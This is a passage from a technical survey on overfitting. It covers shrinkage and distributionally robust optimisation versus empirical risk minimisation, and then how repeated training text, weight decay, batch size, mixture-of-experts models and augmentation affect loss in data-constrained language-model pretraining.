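| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

For any fixed μ other than 0, the gain from shrinkage eventually falls in proportion to 1/n², which is consistent with Lam's theorem. But when μ is no larger than the sampling error, shrinkage halves the excess loss, and the large-sample result is not a good guide with only 100 records.

Lam argues that random variation cancels even this small gain. When μ is 1, shrinkage changes the excess loss on a single sample by about 0.002 in either direction, compared with an average gain of 0.0001. This seems too strong here, because shrinkage also reduces the standard deviation of the excess loss, from 0.0141 to 0.0140. A more practical difficulty is that the best amount of shrinkage depends on μ, the number we are trying to estimate.

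Choosing better from the same data is easier when there are many similar problems. Suppose a chain makes a separate guess for each of 1,000 shops, with ten records per shop, and the shops' true means have a variance of 0.1. The chain can use all 10,000 records to estimate the overall mean and the spread between shops quite accurately. Shrinking each shop's average halfway to the overall mean then cuts the average excess loss from 0.1 to about 0.05. Lam lists this kind of data pooling among the settings where other methods have an advantage.

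Another method can also choose better when the sample is small. For certain inventory problems in which the form of the demand distribution is known but a parameter is not, researchers have found ordering rules that beat simpler methods at every sample size, whatever the parameter's value.

The theorem doesn't cover models whose number of parameters grows with the sample. A penalty can make a large difference for these models, as it did in the convex problems on which plain ERM failed. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, is useful when only a few of many inputs matter.

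The theorem also doesn't apply to choices that aren't smooth, such as the shipper's choice between two options or Maurer and Pontil's example. Lam notes that for some non-smooth problems, a form of DRO that penalises variance can improve the rate from 1/√n to 1/n.

### Beating ERM with optimism

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, look for the small gains that Lam's theorem allows in smooth problems. They consider the usual worst-case version of DRO and an optimistic version, which chooses the decision that does best under a favourable distribution near the sample. A parameter δ is positive for the worst-case version, negative for the optimistic version and 0 for ERM. Moving δ slightly away from 0 changes the average reward on new data by about ρδ/(2n), where ρ depends on the problem.

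Unless ρ is 0, a small step towards caution or optimism, depending on the problem, therefore improves on ERM. The step also adds bias, and the loss from that bias grows like δ², so the best δ is of order 1/n and the gain is of order 1/n².

In one of their simulations, a seller buys units at 9, sells them at 10 and gets nothing for leftovers. Demand is usually slightly above 250, but one time in ten it falls short of 250 by an average of 60. Across 5,000 samples of 30 demands each, ERM earned an average profit of 189 on new data. Every cautious setting they tried did worse, while the best optimistic setting earned 193.

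Optimism helps here because the low demands in a small sample can lead ERM to order far too little, and giving them less weight raises the order. The profit function has a kink, so the simulation doesn't meet the smoothness conditions of the theorem, but it shows that a cautious correction can move the decision in the wrong direction.

Although a small step towards optimism can raise average profit, Gotoh and colleagues show that it also increases the variance of the reward on the sample, which makes the estimated average more sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution. Caution has the opposite effect, so a seller who worries about such errors might prefer it even when it slightly lowers average profit.

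The seller also has to estimate the best δ from the same small sample. Gotoh and colleagues tried this by resampling the data with the bootstrap, in 500 simulated datasets of each size. The sign of δ determines whether the seller should be cautious or optimistic. The estimate had the correct sign 88% of the time with 30 demands, but only 49% of the time with 15, which is about as accurate as guessing at random.

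## How much do language models overfit when text is limited?

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). It assigns each token a probability based on the text so far. Its loss is again cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 5% gives a loss of 3.0. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over a large body of text. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20.

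When training goes through the text only once, the loss on each batch is measured before the model has trained on it, so the training loss stays close to the loss on new text. Training on the same text many times is much closer to empirical risk minimisation on a finite sample. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-million-parameter model on about 3 million tokens for 512 passes. Its loss on those tokens fell below 0.01, so it had practically memorised them, but the repetition made its loss on new text much worse.

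Repeating text during pretraining is becoming harder to avoid. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. Losses and perplexities below come from held-out text unless noted otherwise.

### Repeated text that only loses value

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They found that repeating the training data a few times does almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

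They described the declining value of repeats with a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, 16 passes are worth 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

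This formula is a simplification, because under it extra passes eventually become useless but never raise the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise again with too many passes or too many parameters, but left this out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it. Kim and colleagues also saw the loss rise in both cases when training on 200 million unique tokens with the usual settings. Even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each model, one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

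### A penalty for repetition

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the damage to the formula. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U,

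where N is the number of parameters. The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, a widely used formula from 2022 for models that see each token once. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, the second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of training on too few tokens. Here the third term counts a repeated token as if it were new.

The last term is the overfitting penalty. It grows with R because each further pass lets the model fit chance patterns in the sample more closely, and with N because a larger model can fit more of them. Dividing by U makes the penalty smaller when there is more unique text per parameter. The constant P depends on the training method and is about 0.023 with ordinary settings.

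For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, going from one pass to eight lowers the third term from 1.41 to 0.58 and adds a penalty of 0.20, so the predicted loss falls from 3.90 to 3.27. A ninth pass would lower the third term by another 0.028 but raise the penalty by 0.029, so eight passes are best. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the penalty per pass, and the best number of passes falls to five.

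This one-parameter penalty accounts for 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for the older formula. It also fits better on the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues published. A version with four fitted constants accounts for 99%. Its penalty increases more than proportionally with R, and for the model above it is 0.135 after eight passes, compared with 0.20 in the simple version. The simple version therefore predicts the direction of the effect fairly well but can misjudge its size for a particular model.

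### Does the formula lead to better models?

A formula can fit past training runs well and still lead to a poor choice for the next one, so Lovelace and colleagues tested theirs on new runs. They fixed the unique text at 500 million tokens and the computation at either 10¹⁹ or 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token processed, so with computation fixed, a larger model makes fewer passes over the text. For each formula, they then trained the combination of model size and passes with the lowest predicted loss, using the four-constant version of their own formula.

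| Formula | Choice for 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity | Choice for 2 × 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 390 million parameters, 8 passes | 18.95 | 700 million, 10 passes | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million, 6 passes | 18.65 | 950 million, 7 passes | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million, 5 passes | 18.48 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes | 17.73 |

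With either of the older formulas, doubling the computation produced a worse model. Comparing 17.73 with 20.44 somewhat overstates the progress, because the Chinchilla law was not designed for repeated text. Comparing 17.73 with 19.34 is fairer. That gap is still large relative to the variation between runs, since a second run of the 700-million model with five passes gave 18.52 instead of 18.48.

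The older advice was that, as computation increases, the number of passes over the text should grow slightly faster than the number of parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace this to the constants in the older formula, which came from another group's models. When they re-estimated those constants from the single-pass runs in the 2023 study, the older formula also favoured larger models and fewer passes.

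### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. For plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as the penalty on squared length in regularised ERM. The usual strength for language models is 0.1, which many teams have copied from earlier recipes.

Raising it to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. For the model with 500 million parameters and 200 million tokens, the one-parameter formula then puts the best number of passes at ten instead of five, and the lowest loss at 3.14 instead of 3.31. But strong weight decay also raises E, so it has a cost that more text can't remove:

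| Weight decay | P | E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

When fresh text is plentiful, the weakest weight decay in the table works best. Stronger decay becomes more useful as computation grows relative to the amount of text. With 250 million unique tokens, decay values of 0.1 and 1.0 should perform equally well at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best predicted combinations gave perplexities of 23.13 with a decay of 0.1 and 20.34 with 1.0.

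Kim and colleagues had already found that strong weight decay helps. They tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of passes, and the best weight decay rose from 0.8 for 150 million parameters to 3.2 for 1.4 billion. With these settings, every increase in model size lowered the loss. A curve through the losses at the four sizes levels off at 3.43, their estimate of the loss with unlimited parameters.

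They then did better than that estimate by averaging the predictions of three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each. The estimated limit for an unlimited number of such models was 3.34. It fell to 3.27 when each model made more passes over the training text with less weight decay, although this made the individual models overfit more. Averaging probably helps because separately trained models fit different accidental patterns in the training text, and these partly cancel out.

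### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, which can be many times smaller than the total.

Jha and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones at 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, with up to 8.5 billion parameters in total. They fixed the number of training tokens at 20 per active parameter and varied how many of those tokens were unique. Repeating data began to degrade the dense models at about eight passes and the mixtures at four. The mixtures still had lower loss than the dense models at 16 passes, but higher loss at 32.

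The total number of parameters seems to determine the damage from repetition. Repetition affected a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as mixture-of-experts models with 158 and 244 million parameters in total, although only 80 million of theirs were active. This agrees with the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues if its N counts every parameter. Routing may also add to the damage in mixtures, because the router settles early in training on which tokens go to which expert, so each expert repeatedly receives the same small share of the text.

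Most of the apparent disagreement between the two groups about weight decay comes from the different values they tested. Jha and colleagues found no measurable effect from values between 0.05 and 0.4, although dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped a great deal. The large gains from weight decay elsewhere came from values of about 1 or more. Some disagreement remains, because Lovelace and colleagues measured a 44% fall in P at 0.5, just above Jha's range. The learning rate and the number of steps also affect how much the parameters shrink, so the same setting may not be equally strong in two studies.

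### Smaller batches

Each training step averages the slope of the loss over a batch of sequences. Smaller batches make this average noisier, which is usually a drawback, but *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that the noise helps when text repeats. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 billion unique tokens, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of passes through the text from 8 to 20. Batches of 16 did worse than batches of 64 because the additional steps kept lowering the training loss without improving predictions on new text.

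These gains take time, because twenty passes in batches of 64 require 20 times as many steps as eight passes in batches of 512, and the steps have to happen one after another.

The result also qualifies the findings on weight decay. At a batch size of 64, a weight decay of 0.3 was best for a single pass and remained best for up to 20 passes. Tuning weight decay mattered more with large batches or very little text. Noise and weight decay therefore seem to have overlapping effects, so we can't add up the gains that separate studies report for each.

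### Changing the text on every pass

Training-time augmentation alters the text a little each time, so that the model never sees exactly the same example twice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on a model with 150 million parameters and only 75 million tokens:

| Change during training | Lowest loss | Best pass |
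|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half the sequences, and sometimes predict further ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Combining changes did not always help. Replacing 15% of the tokens and predicting further ahead each worked well alone, but together they gave 3.995, hardly better than no change. The replacements probably destroyed the nearby context that the longer-range predictions needed.

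The improvement of 0.21 might be smaller against a model with stronger weight decay, since the comparison model's was only 0.033. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million unique tokens and lowered its loss from 3.88 to 3.42 by tuning the weight decay and other settings. Also training on partly hidden inputs lowered the loss by only a further 0.006 for their smallest model, with 72 million parameters, and about 0.03 for their largest, with 1.4 billion. They estimate that this is still worth about 1.3 times as much unique text. Nobody has yet shown how much of the gain from random replacement would remain with strong weight decay.

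### What is a repeated token worth?

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text without a fitted formula. They trained models of the same size for one pass over different amounts of fresh text, then found the amount that would give the same loss as a run that repeated its text. If two passes over 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 1.9 billion, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

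Across models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a second pass over the same text was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes when training processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when it processed 300. Of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss, which the 2023 formula can't represent.

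Their results also explain why studies disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. With the unique text fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 on web pages. Both findings fit a penalty that depends on R × N/U, as the simple penalty does.

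Chai and Xiong disagree with Lovelace and colleagues about what to do with more computation. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and a higher loss for any run that uses more computation. Yet the model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes beat all the smaller ones in the perplexity table. That model processed only 0.7 tokens per parameter, and the predictions don't cover ratios below five. Their recipe also had no weight decay or dropout. The larger model's result is therefore better evidence about such low ratios than an extrapolation from the small models, though it doesn't show that model size can keep growing without limit.

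The order of the text matters too. Repeating each portion many times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with going through the whole text on every pass. It also nearly closed the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the loss on training text and the loss on new text. The theory allows a worse model to have a smaller gap.

### Agreement with the theory

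The simple penalty grows like N/U, which resembles the excess loss of order *d*/*n* in smooth problems with *d* parameters and *n* records. The resemblance is loose because the penalty is a fitted curve that also depends on the number of passes, the models often have more parameters than tokens, and neighbouring tokens in a document are far from independent.

Regularisation behaves much as the theory suggests. In linear regression with more parameters than records, a well-tuned penalty can remove the peak of double descent, so that larger models keep doing better. Kim and colleagues saw the same steady improvement in language models once they tuned the weight decay. A second pass of stochastic gradient descent can ruin the decision in the worst convex problems, but it helps language models nearly as much as fresh text does, so ordinary text is evidently not one of those worst cases.

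None of these experiments reaches the scale of the largest commercial models. Lovelace and colleagues based their penalty for repeated text on runs with 25 to 500 million parameters and at most 800 million unique tokens, though their later tests went up to 5 billion parameters. The 2023 study used more text, but its largest models had under 9 billion parameters. Min extrapolated to 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, and estimated that the best run would make about 214 passes over the text and take 22.6 years on 6,144 processors. Min offers this only as an illustration, because 10 trillion tokens is thousands of times more text than the experiments used.
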